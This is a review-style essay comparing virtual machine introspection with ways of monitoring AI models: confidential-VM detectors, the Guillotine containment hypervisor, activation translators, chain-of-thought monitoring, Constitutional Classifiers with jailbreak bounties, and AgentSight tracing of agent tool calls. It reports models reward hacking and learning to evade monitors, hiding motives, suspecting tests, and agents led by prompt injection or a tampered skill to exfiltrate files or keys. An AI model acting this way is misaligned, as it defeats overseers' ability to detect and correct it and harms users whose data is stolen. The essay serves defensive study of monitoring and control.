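Even a tool that interprets memory perfectly has to read it at the right time. According to Jain and colleagues, searching kernel memory takes between tens of milliseconds and several minutes, so most tools search only periodically. One system they cite took 50 milliseconds per scan and kept its overhead to 1% by scanning every five seconds.

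The system keeps its overhead that low by not scanning 99% of the time. A malicious process that starts at a random moment and runs for one second has only about a one in five chance of overlapping with any part of a scan. Scanning every second would guarantee an overlap, but it would increase the overhead to 5% if overhead rises in proportion to scan frequency. Periodic scans suit attacks that leave lasting changes. When a scan finds such a change, a typical system just shuts the virtual machine down and alerts an administrator.

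More frequent scans would still miss some violations. Some rules concern a sequence of operations, such as which program sent a particular network packet, and a single snapshot may not contain enough information to reconstruct the sequence.

Continuous inspection can prevent an attack. Like Livewire's memory access enforcer, all the prevention systems in the review use some form of memory protection. Memory protection adds little overhead for data that rarely changes, but kernels often store addresses that should stay fixed on the same page as values that change constantly, so the hypervisor has to interrupt many legitimate writes. This made one system, Lares, much slower. A later system, HookSafe, avoided the problem by moving the addresses to a separate protected area, which required changes to the kernel's code.

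Intercepting every write would take too much processing time to be practical, and could still miss violations that involve several writes. Bauman and colleagues explain that a hypervisor that emulates each of the guest's instructions can observe all of them, but runs much more slowly than one that lets the guest use the processor directly. The faster kind normally gets only snapshots, when a hardware event returns control to it.

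Special hardware might offer a compromise. Several research groups have designed devices that watch the traffic between processor and memory and trigger a scan when sensitive data changes. These devices can monitor areas much smaller than a memory page, but at the time of the review they existed only in simulators and on reprogrammable chips.

The cost of a detector also depends on where it runs. A desktop computer often has spare processor capacity, but a cloud provider could sell that capacity to another customer. Cloud customers may also have privacy concerns. Patagonix, one of the tools in the review, identifies programs by looking up their fingerprints in an external database, which shows an outsider what a customer is running.

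### Introspection when the hypervisor cannot read memory

Confidential virtual machines prevent the hypervisor from seeing inside the guest. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, explains that the processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot access. The processor also encrypts the guest's registers whenever control returns to the hypervisor. The hypervisor still allocates memory, schedules the guest and can shut it down at any time. Encryption does not stop an intruder from breaking in over the network, so the virtual machine's owner still has reason to want a detector.

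*00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) restored introspection on AMD processors by putting a detector back inside the virtual machine. These processors offer four privilege levels within a confidential machine. The detector runs at the highest level and the operating system at a lower one, so an intruder who controls the kernel still cannot reach the detector. The owner sends requests and receives results over an encrypted connection. The design assumes that the cloud operator and the intruder do not collude, since the operator could help the intruder remove evidence before an inspection.

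On Intel processors, *TETD* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the detector its own memory and virtual processor inside the confidential machine. The hypervisor blocks access to that memory while the detector is idle, and pauses everything else in the machine while the detector is inspecting it. In benchmarks, TETD slowed the machine by 0.1% to 6.8%. It relies on the hypervisor to carry out these steps correctly and not to collude with the intruder. If the hypervisor errs or colludes, the detector loses its protection from the intruder, but the hypervisor still cannot read the machine's memory.

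RealmEye, which runs in a protected layer on Arm processors, does not rely on the hypervisor in this way. Qu and colleagues designed it with language models in mind. A company that serves a model from a rented computer may want to hide the model's weights and its users' messages from the cloud provider. It can put the whole system, including the operating system and the model-serving software, in a confidential machine with little modification. But an intruder who gains control of the kernel could still steal the weights or tamper with the model's answers.

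RealmEye scans the guest's memory just before the guest resumes, so the guest stays frozen during the scan. It encrypts the result, which the hypervisor passes to the owner but cannot read. The simulated test used Diamorphine, a publicly available rootkit. One check found the hidden process by following the kernel's own list. A second examined the table of functions that programs use to request services from the kernel, and identified both entries the rootkit had changed. Neither check raised a false alarm on a clean kernel.

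The first check took about 1.2 million processor cycles for a machine with 50 processes. The second took 192 million, mostly because RealmEye has to search for the table instead of accepting an address from an untrusted source. These figures are a poor guide to the delay on real hardware because the simulator doesn't model the processor's caches, and no commercial processor with Arm's technology was available to test on.

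Qu and colleagues also write that they know of no public work on introspection for Intel's confidential machines. TETD, presented a year earlier, is a counterexample.

The strong semantic gap appears to remain open. One of RealmEye's stated goals is to produce trustworthy results even when a rootkit fully controls the guest's kernel, which would close the gap, but its tests do not go that far. In them, the Diamorphine rootkit hid a process from programs inside the guest but left the kernel's own process list intact, so reading that list accurately was enough to find the process. RealmEye also takes the layout of the task structure from the original kernel file, so it depends on the running kernel still using that layout. 00SEVen and TETD mainly address isolation, meaning where a detector can run safely.

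## Guillotine: a proposed hypervisor for AI models, and where the comparison breaks

Guillotine is a proposed new kind of hypervisor that treats the AI model as a possible intruder, whereas RealmEye protects a language model from one. *GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes the design for future models powerful enough to threaten humanity. It is a paper for an operating systems workshop and reports no implementation or measurements. Much of the design concerns containing the model, with measures as extreme as flooding the data centre. The rest concerns observing the model, and applies Livewire's approach to AI.

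### Separate cores and supervised ports

An ordinary hypervisor shares a processor with its guests, so both leave traces in the same caches and other internal circuits. A guest that cannot read the hypervisor's memory can sometimes still use these traces to infer what the hypervisor is doing. Garfinkel and Rosenblum accepted that a guest could probably detect Livewire's hypervisor. Mickens and colleagues consider such leaks unacceptable, because a malicious model could use them to learn how to escape.

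Guillotine therefore divides the processor cores into two groups: model cores, which run only the model's code, and hypervisor cores, which run only the hypervisor's. Each group has its own memory, and no wiring connects the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor, however, can pause a model core, read and change its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time, or set an alert for when the model uses a particular memory location. It can also prevent the model from creating new executable code.

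A model core cannot contact the network, a disk or a GPU directly. It writes a request to a small region of shared memory and interrupts a hypervisor core. The hypervisor core examines the request, operates the device if the request is reasonable, and writes the result to the same memory. Mickens and colleagues call these channels ports. Because all input and output pass through them, the hypervisor can log everything the model receives and sends. An agent's harness also receives the model's requests and carries out or rejects each one, but it usually lacks this hardware protection.

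The hypervisor can also inspect and alter each step of the forward pass, the series of calculations that produces a token. GPUs do most of these calculations, and Mickens and colleagues do not work out how to copy activations from them quickly enough. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tackles that problem on ordinary hardware. Its tool, DMI-Lib, copies selected activations to a buffer on the GPU, and software on the main processor exports them while the model keeps running. This added 0.4% to 6.8% to the running time of offline jobs and about 6% on average when serving live requests. The connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer limits how much the tool can export. When activations arrive faster than they can be exported, the operator must either slow the model down or leave some requests unobserved,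 which resembles Livewire's choice between failing closed and failing open.

### The missing detector

Mickens and colleagues leave open how to decide whether a model is misbehaving. They treat the detector as a "black box" that receives the hypervisor's observations and returns a verdict, which can lead to tighter restrictions on the model. They list some methods compatible with Guillotine, such as filters for prompts and responses, and techniques that interrupt the forward pass when the activations look dangerous. They say the best choice depends on the model.

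The detector is nevertheless part of Guillotine's trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Mickens and colleagues want engineers to prove mathematically that the hypervisor's software is free of certain errors. Proving the detector correct in the same way would require first defining misbehaviour precisely, which they call a subtle matter.

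In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) divide the problem in the same way. They designed circuits that, in simulation, slow a GPU by up to 80% when a trigger arrives, and they describe detection as an "active and orthogonal research problem". Gradual slowing at least suits an unreliable detector, because the operator can respond to a weak suspicion without shutting everything down.

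Guillotine would thus give a monitor isolation and access to raw data, but it would not close the semantic gap.

### Activations have no manual

Each layer of an AI agent has a rough counterpart in a virtual machine. Activations correspond to the guest's memory, tool calls to its requests to devices, and the chain of thought to the guest's reports about itself, such as the output of ps. The comparison works best for tool calls. The harness defines their format, so outside software can read them reliably, although the model's reasons for making them may still be unclear.

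Activations are much harder to interpret. *Unveiling Dynamic Binary Instrumentation Techniques* (2025) notes that introspection depends on detailed knowledge of the operating system. That knowledge exists because programmers decided what each field in a task structure would hold. Anyone who runs an open-weight model knows which layer and token each set of activations belongs to, but the meaning of those numbers arose during training, and no programmer specified it.

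Some memory-analysis tools also learn from examples. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* uses machine learning instead of handcrafted rules to analyze memory from OpenSSH, a remote-login program. Researchers can check the results against the program's source code, but they have no such reference for activations. Many introspection tools also rely on a clean copy of the operating system from before any intruder changed it. A language model may have no clean copy, because the same weights can produce both its misconduct and its ordinary work.

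The nearest thing to a manual is a trained translator. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The verbalizer, V, turns an activation h into a short description. The reconstructor, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error:

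error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers score each reconstruction by the share of the variation in activations that it accounts for. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their translators scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have led to discoveries the researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language well before the model wrote any of it, which suggested the model had mistaken the user for a native speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

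However, the training objective does not require a description to be true. The descriptions contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. They were more reliable about general themes than about details. For example, one description of a passage on Korean history cited a source that the passage did not mention. A reader can catch such errors by checking the text, but cannot directly check a claim about what the model believes. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

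### An account written by the watched system

The chain of thought needs no translator because it is already in ordinary language. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues call this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. But the monitored model writes the chain of thought itself, and Mickens and colleagues warn that this text can misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

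Livewire's lie detector could check the guest's unreliable list of processes against the one in memory because both lists identified processes by the same numbers. A monitor has no comparable list of a model's intentions to check against the model's written reasoning.

Translated activations offer a partial substitute. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which summarizes research by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, describes a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. The translations suggested that the model suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never wrote this. In real conversations with users, the figure was below 1%. This difference is in the expected direction, and the translations also mentioned testing less often when the researchers made evaluation prompts more realistic. Still, the researchers cannot observe the model's beliefs,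 and they warn against reading the percentages as a measure of how strongly it suspects a test.

### Verdicts that change the model

A monitor for a language model can change the model it monitors if the developer uses its verdicts as a training signal. An alarm from Livewire did not change the guest that triggered it, though malware authors do adapt to detectors.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They trained it on coding problems that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it when a monitor flagged a response. They repeated each experiment ten times, and most runs still ended in reward hacking, whether the monitor was a probe or a language model that read the output. The model had learned to evade the monitors, and in the runs with probes, training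 had also changed its activations.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would hold up. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly reversing some correct verdicts. Even at 70% accuracy, these matched or outperformed real monitors that were initially at least as accurate. Random errors give the model no pattern to exploit, so its incentive to cheat depends on the expected reward. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating had an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

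Wong and colleagues used these findings to design better monitors for two other tasks, medical chat and writing biographies, and some of these monitors kept reward hacking at the level seen before training. A developer can also avoid this direct feedback by using a monitor only to raise alarms, although the developer may still retrain or replace a model in response to the alarms.

### Isolated code and independent evidence

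These differences suggest that isolating a monitor's code stops the watched system from altering the monitor but does not make the monitor's evidence independent of that system. None of the papers draws this distinction in quite these terms. It extends Bauman and colleagues' definition of a monitor, in which the state being checked always comes from the watched machine.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) is a recent prototype that monitors tool calls and the requests that programs make to the operating system. It runs in hardware-protected memory on an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU and, unlike Guillotine, does not trust the hypervisor. For each task, KNOX lists the expected tool calls and permitted system requests, and blocks actions that do not match. It records every action and verdict as signed evidence that several regulators can check independently. Producing this evidence adds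 less than 1% overhead.

KNOX provides strong isolation, but Duddu and colleagues assume that the models come from trusted public sources and that an attacker can manipulate only the outside material an agent reads. A planner, which is itself a model, generates the expected sequence of tool calls. If the planner were untrustworthy, KNOX could produce a tamper-resistant record of an agent following a bad plan.

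*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a model's activations instead. The design borrows from Linux Security Modules, a framework in which the kernel consults a security policy before it allows a sensitive operation. The system holds back the model's output until the required checks have run. In one test, it reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 39.4% to 3.3%, while wrongful refusals of harmless ones rose from 0.8% to 3.1%.

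Zhang and colleagues acknowledge limits to their analogy. Their system lacks the kernel's isolation and resistance to tampering, so they have to assume that the model and the software that runs it are not compromised. A Linux security module checks the actual operation, such as opening a file, whereas a probe gives only a statistical signal. Activations are also less clearly separated than a virtual machine's memory, because one forward pass often serves many users at once. When the researchers removed the bookkeeping that ties evidence to the right request, the system released 878 responses that the same policy would otherwise have refused.

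Outside software can read all four layers, given access, but the evidence has different origins:

| Layer | Who or what produces the evidence |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Users and outside sources supply the inputs; the model writes the outputs |
| Tool calls | The model writes the request; other software carries it out and returns the result |
| Chain of thought | The model writes it |
| Activations | The model's computation produces them; a probe or another model interprets them |

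The result of a tool call is the most independent of these after the inputs, provided the agent cannot alter the software that reports it. Activations are harder to place because the model does not write them for a reader, but training can change them, as Wong and colleagues found. The interpreter may not be independent either, since the verbalizer and reconstructor both start as copies of the model they interpret. So do activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

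An interpreter can be useful even if it shares an origin with the model it interprets. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an interpreter from a model that other researchers had trained to hide a motive. According to Anthropic, an AI auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the interpreter and in less than 3% without it. The auditor had no access to the training data that had implanted the motive.

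The strongest objection to the distinction is that a system may be unable to falsify evidence even when it produces all of it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites earlier work finding that written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently difficult tasks. A model that has to work through a plan in writing cannot omit the plan and still carry it out. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues relied on the same principle when they built signatures from fields that an intruder could not change without breaking something. On this view, the origin of the evidence matters less than how much falsifying it would impair the system.

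This is a good reason not to dismiss the chain of thought, but it applies only when the misconduct requires difficult reasoning. Editing a test may not require it, and the models that UK AISI tested often cheated without writing any reasoning about it. The protection could also disappear if developers changed their training methods or built models that reason without words. A model's computation always depends on its activations, but the probes still became unreliable in Wong and colleagues' experiments, where the model kept cheating as its activations changed.

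## Constitutional Classifiers: monitoring inputs and outputs

Monitoring the text of a conversation doesn't require Guillotine's special hardware or access to activations. A separate model can read what the user sends and what the main model replies, and block either one. Anthropic uses monitors of this kind, called Constitutional Classifiers, mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The threat they guard against usually comes from the user. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user may find a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around the model's safeguards.

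Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) presented the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a field. A novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions, and could get them with a universal jailbreak. The paper suggests that developers could also write rules to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, but does not test this.

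### From written rules to training data

The constitution lists, in ordinary language, the kinds of content the classifiers should block or allow. The chemical-weapons version forbids "purifying restricted chemicals" and permits explaining high-school chemistry. The permitted list also includes phishing scams and counterfeit money, because these classifiers screen only for chemical weapons and leave other harms to the model's own training.

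Sharma and colleagues turned the constitution into training data as follows:

1. A language model with no training to refuse wrote questions that covered all the categories.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless replies to each question, and another model removed any accidental refusals.
3. The researchers multiplied the examples by translating and rewording them, and added simulated jailbreaks.
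4. They added a large pool of ordinary questions and answers, labelled as harmless, to reduce false alarms.
5. They trained language models to predict the labels.

When a new threat appears, Anthropic can therefore edit the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

The input classifier reads the whole prompt before classifying it. The output classifier's task is harder because chatbots show users a reply while the model is still writing it. After every token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the reply.

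In training, the classifier sees complete replies of T tokens with a label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If p_k is its estimate after k tokens, training minimises

loss = λ · L + Σ CE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1 to T

CE, the cross-entropy, is −log p_k for a harmful reply and −log(1 − p_k) for a harmless one, so it penalises confident mistakes most. L measures how well the classifier predicts the next token of the text. Including it with weight λ helps keep training stable.

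During training, p_k gradually changes from the score at token k to the highest score up to that token. The highest score matches how the system works in use, since it cannot resume a reply that it has stopped. If the threshold is 0.6 and the first four scores are 0.05, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the system stops the reply at the third token, and the fourth score has no effect.

An output classifier is of little use if it recognises a harmful reply only at the end, because the user will already have read it. Sharma and colleagues checked for this problem in 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, cutting each blocked reply at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17% of attempts), the part the user would have seen was already harmful.

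### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that produced answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. The researchers told participants how the system worked, and usually let them resubmit once after learning which answers had counted. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

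None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report succeeded on more than five. One report had appeared to be a complete success because of a fault in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

The prototype achieved this but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would be too many refusals for a real product. The researchers then built a more practical version from a smaller model, with a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on automatically generated jailbreak attempts, including kinds absent from its training data. The guarded model blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points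 on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and by more on chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

These results are less impressive together than they seem, because they come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused almost half of all traffic. The practical version faced only a fixed set of automated attacks on ten questions, which could not adapt to the defence as human attackers can. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against the first generation, presumably in testing after the original paper.

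Even a leaky classifier could make a long project much harder, however. Sharma and colleagues model a scientific process as a series of steps that must all succeed. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time with fully detailed advice and 50% of the time with partial advice. Based on their most successful tester, they assume that a user of the guarded model gets full detail on 60% of steps and partial detail on the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then

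0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of success is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, with an unguarded model and 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million, with a guarded one. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each step is a single, independent attempt. As the paper acknowledges, someone whose experiment fails can often ask another question and recover.

### Reading the prompt and reply together

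The 2025 output classifier reads a reply without the prompt that led to it, which makes some ordinary sentences hard to judge. "Yes, but use twice as much" could be about bread dough or a prohibited subject. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could exploit the separation between the input and output classifiers. It replaces both with an exchange classifier, which assesses the prompt and then checks the reply in small batches of tokens, with the prompt as context.

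An exchange classifier takes more compute to run because a larger model has to process the output. The researchers reduced this by having a classifier that needs less compute check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to the better classifier. In the final system, the first classifier checks the monitored model's activations.

Testers tried to get each design to answer eight forbidden questions. In the table, an attack is high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

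| Design | High-risk attacks found | Rate per 1,000 queries | Computing cost relative to the older design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

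The counts are too small to rank the three newer designs. Even the comparison between the first two rows is weak by itself. At the older design's rate, testers would have found only about four high-risk attacks in 226,000 queries, so finding two could easily be luck. Across all three designs that read both sides, however, testers found eight in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate. This comparison is still imperfect because the models, questions and payments varied between rounds. Expert testers outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks against the two-stage design, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

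The final system would have refused 0.05% of queries in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. This was a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without blocking it. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system's rate of 0.38%, as reported in the 2025 paper. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design for their own comparison, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The saving in computation is much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

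### Deployment in 2026

Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. The system usually passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, and tells the user about the switch.

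This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic. Five percent is a hundred times the 0.05% rate for Sonnet 4.5, but a session can contain many queries, and the new classifiers covered far more topics. Anthropic had also deliberately made them overcautious, and at first they blocked almost all biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in testing. Fable 5 still hands over professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

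Before Fable 5 launched, an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. The US government then imposed export controls on the model because of a jailbreak. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked that jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers one known technique and does not show how well the classifier would block a new one.

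Hours of human testing also provide less reassurance than they used to. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated attacker and compared it with people in its own bug bounties. Across eight questions and three generations of biological-weapons classifiers, the automated attacker matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

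### Isolation and gaps in coverage

The classifiers resist tampering well because they run on the developer's servers as separate models, so neither the user nor the guarded model can edit their rules or change their scores. Like Livewire's library, which had to read memory from a possibly hostile guest, they have to read text from a possibly hostile user, and that text may mislead them but cannot switch them off.

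Isolating a monitor doesn't help when traffic doesn't pass through it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, an article by Constantin (2026) for The Next Web, reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. In Livewire's terms, the system failed open, so the conversations continued without a monitor and without anyone needing to tamper with the classifiers or evade them. Some exemptions are deliberate. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic said it let some users access models whose output these classifiers did not restrict.

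A newer method gives up some isolation to save money. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude judge the safety of each conversation right after it responds. This is cheap because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false-positive rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, separate classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those it considered high priority. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which may be wrong. Since June, the method has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

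Self-assessment makes more sense for detecting misuse by the user than misconduct by the model, because a model that wanted to conceal its misconduct could omit it from its own report. Even then, a user who has misled the model during a conversation may also have compromised its assessment.

### Harm that leaves no sign in the text

Inputs and outputs are the easiest evidence to read. Even though the classifier doesn't explain its score, a person can compare a flagged exchange with the constitution and see whether the classifier made a mistake. The semantic gap is therefore narrow when the rules concern what a text contains, but much wider when the harm depends on why someone wants the information.

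Biology has many such cases. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A vaccine developer and a weapons programme could send the same request. A classifier that reads only the text must give both the same score, so it will either block both or allow both, whatever the threshold and however well it is trained. Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers wider access, which relies on information about the user that isn't in the conversation.

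Misuse can also be spread over many conversations, none of which is alarming alone. Anthropic says that stopping organised espionage takes more than blocking individual outputs, and can require investigators to look for patterns across many users. This requires stored records, so Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days. For customers who do not allow it to retain their data, Anthropic is publicly beta-testing a separate product that looks for misuse across many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) explained that the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. This protects the customer's privacy but leaves the evidence with the organisation whose employees may be under suspicion.

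A text classifier cannot observe the computation that produced a reply or what happens after someone acts on it, so, like a network-based intrusion detector, it has to infer both. This matters less for a chatbot that gives out dangerous instructions, because the harmful content is in the text. Sharma and colleagues tested only that setting, with preset questions, and left other uses open. An agent may do harm through the commands it runs on a computer, and its closing message may give no sign of it, as with the rewritten test.

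## AgentSight: monitoring tool calls and their effects on the computer

When an agent works on a computer, the harness logs each tool call it carries out. The operating system handles whatever the call sets off, such as starting programs, opening files and connecting to other computers, and can record those events too.

According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a modern harness records the prompts, the chain of thought, the agent's replies, and every tool call with its arguments and result. But it doesn't record the individual steps within a tool call. The operating system records system calls, the requests that programs send to the kernel, and a single tool call can produce thousands of them.

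### One command, many events

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, give an example that involves a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a certain kind of work. An attacker has altered a skill for checking citations so that it tells the agent to run one extra script. The agent's log shows one command, which ran the script and finished without an error. The operating system did the following:

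1. It started a shell, which ran the script.
2. It let a file-transfer program open the user's private login key.
3. It connected that program to an outside server.
4. It started Python, which ran the citation check that the user expected.

The user gets a normal result, and the harness has no record of the second and third steps. A harmless tool call can also produce many actions. In one ordinary run of the citation task, a single piece of code connected to the Crossref database 35 times to look up seven titles.

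The number of programs a tool call starts depends heavily on the agent framework. Hong (2026), in *AgentLens*, ran ten frameworks on the same 11 coding tasks and counted the programs started per logged call. The median was 117.2 for MetaGPT, 51.6 for SWE-agent and 3.0 for CAMEL. This is partly because the frameworks define a "tool call" differently, which is a reason not to compare their logs line by line.

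The logged command may not be the one that ran. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex had made on developers' Windows machines. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the calls containing code, escape sequences or long text before they reached the program, for instance by cutting them short or dropping backslashes. When it changed backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error 80.7% of the time. An investigator with only the log would blame the model for these failures.

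The system record also has gaps. If an agent sends an email through an online service, the operating system may record only an encrypted connection, whereas the tool call contains the message.

### How AgentSight links the two records

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that captures an agent's exchanges with its model alongside the system events that follow. The tool uses eBPF, which lets an administrator run small programs inside the Linux kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. The kernel checks each program before loading it and rejects any that it cannot show to have bounded control flow and valid memory accesses, so a faulty monitor is unlikely to hang or crash the machine (Cui, Gu and colleagues, *Agent-Warden*, 2026).

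The agent's exchanges with the model are encrypted on the network. AgentSight attaches to the agent's encryption library and copies the text just before encryption or just after decryption, which requires no change to the agent. It cannot read reasoning that the model's provider encrypts separately, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

AgentSight monitors system events by watching the kernel for new processes, opened files and network connections. A busy computer produces many of these, so a filter inside the kernel tracks which process started which and passes on only events from the agent and its descendants.

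AgentSight then has to work out which model response led to which events. It uses three clues:

- **Ancestry:** the process descends from the agent.
- **Timing:** the event happened within a short window after the response, between 100 and 500 milliseconds long.
- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

Suppose the model issues a tool call to run a script called build.sh, and a fifth of a second later a process descended from the agent opens a file with that name. The process's ancestry, the timing and the file name all match, so AgentSight links the two events. It sends the combined trace to a second language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, which returns a written explanation and a confidence score. This happens in the background, so AgentSight reviews actions but does not block them.

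Livewire had to reconstruct a list of processes from raw memory. AgentSight mostly avoids this difficulty because its programs run inside the kernel, which already stores the names of processes and files. It is still difficult to judge whether the events serve the user's purpose. Both problems have been called a semantic gap, but Zheng and colleagues use the term for the gap between an agent's intentions and its actions on the system, which a description of kernel memory cannot close.

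### Overhead and case studies

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times under each condition. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later measured AgentSight on three similar tasks, with five runs.

| Task | Time without AgentSight | Time with AgentSight | Overhead | Overhead measured by Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% | 4.5% |
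| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The overhead is clearly small, but these figures are less precise than they look. When Bühler and colleagues timed agents repeatedly on the same task, the standard deviation ranged from 7% to 85% of the median, so three or five runs are too few to measure a difference of a few percent. The second model's analysis also costs money, which the timings do not include.

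The main security test was a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a software project whose introductory file directed it to a web page containing a hidden instruction. The agent then read a system file listing the computer's user accounts and sent it to an outside server, as if this were part of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events from the first visit to the page to the final upload, and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high-confidence attack score because the actions did not fit the task.

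In another case, AgentSight identified an agent that kept repeating a failed web search with the same wrong arguments. In a third, it showed that six coding agents were delaying each other by locking files.

These tests are case studies, and Zheng and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates. The tests show that AgentSight can recognise an attack its designers planted, but not how often it would miss an attack or flag an agent doing ordinary work.

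AgentSight's linking method also limits what it can attribute to an agent. A file that an agent writes may affect an unrelated program hours later, after the timing window has closed. AgentLoupe addresses this by labelling the files and connections an agent touches and passing the label to whatever uses them next. In two case studies, it traced delayed effects back to the model exchange that caused them, with an overhead of 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels connect unrelated events or miss real connections. Agent-Warden labels files in a similar way, and it reconstructed the full chain in all 120 runs of one scripted scenario. But it deliberately errs towards too many links. When a labelled process ends, its parent gets the label even if no data passed between them.

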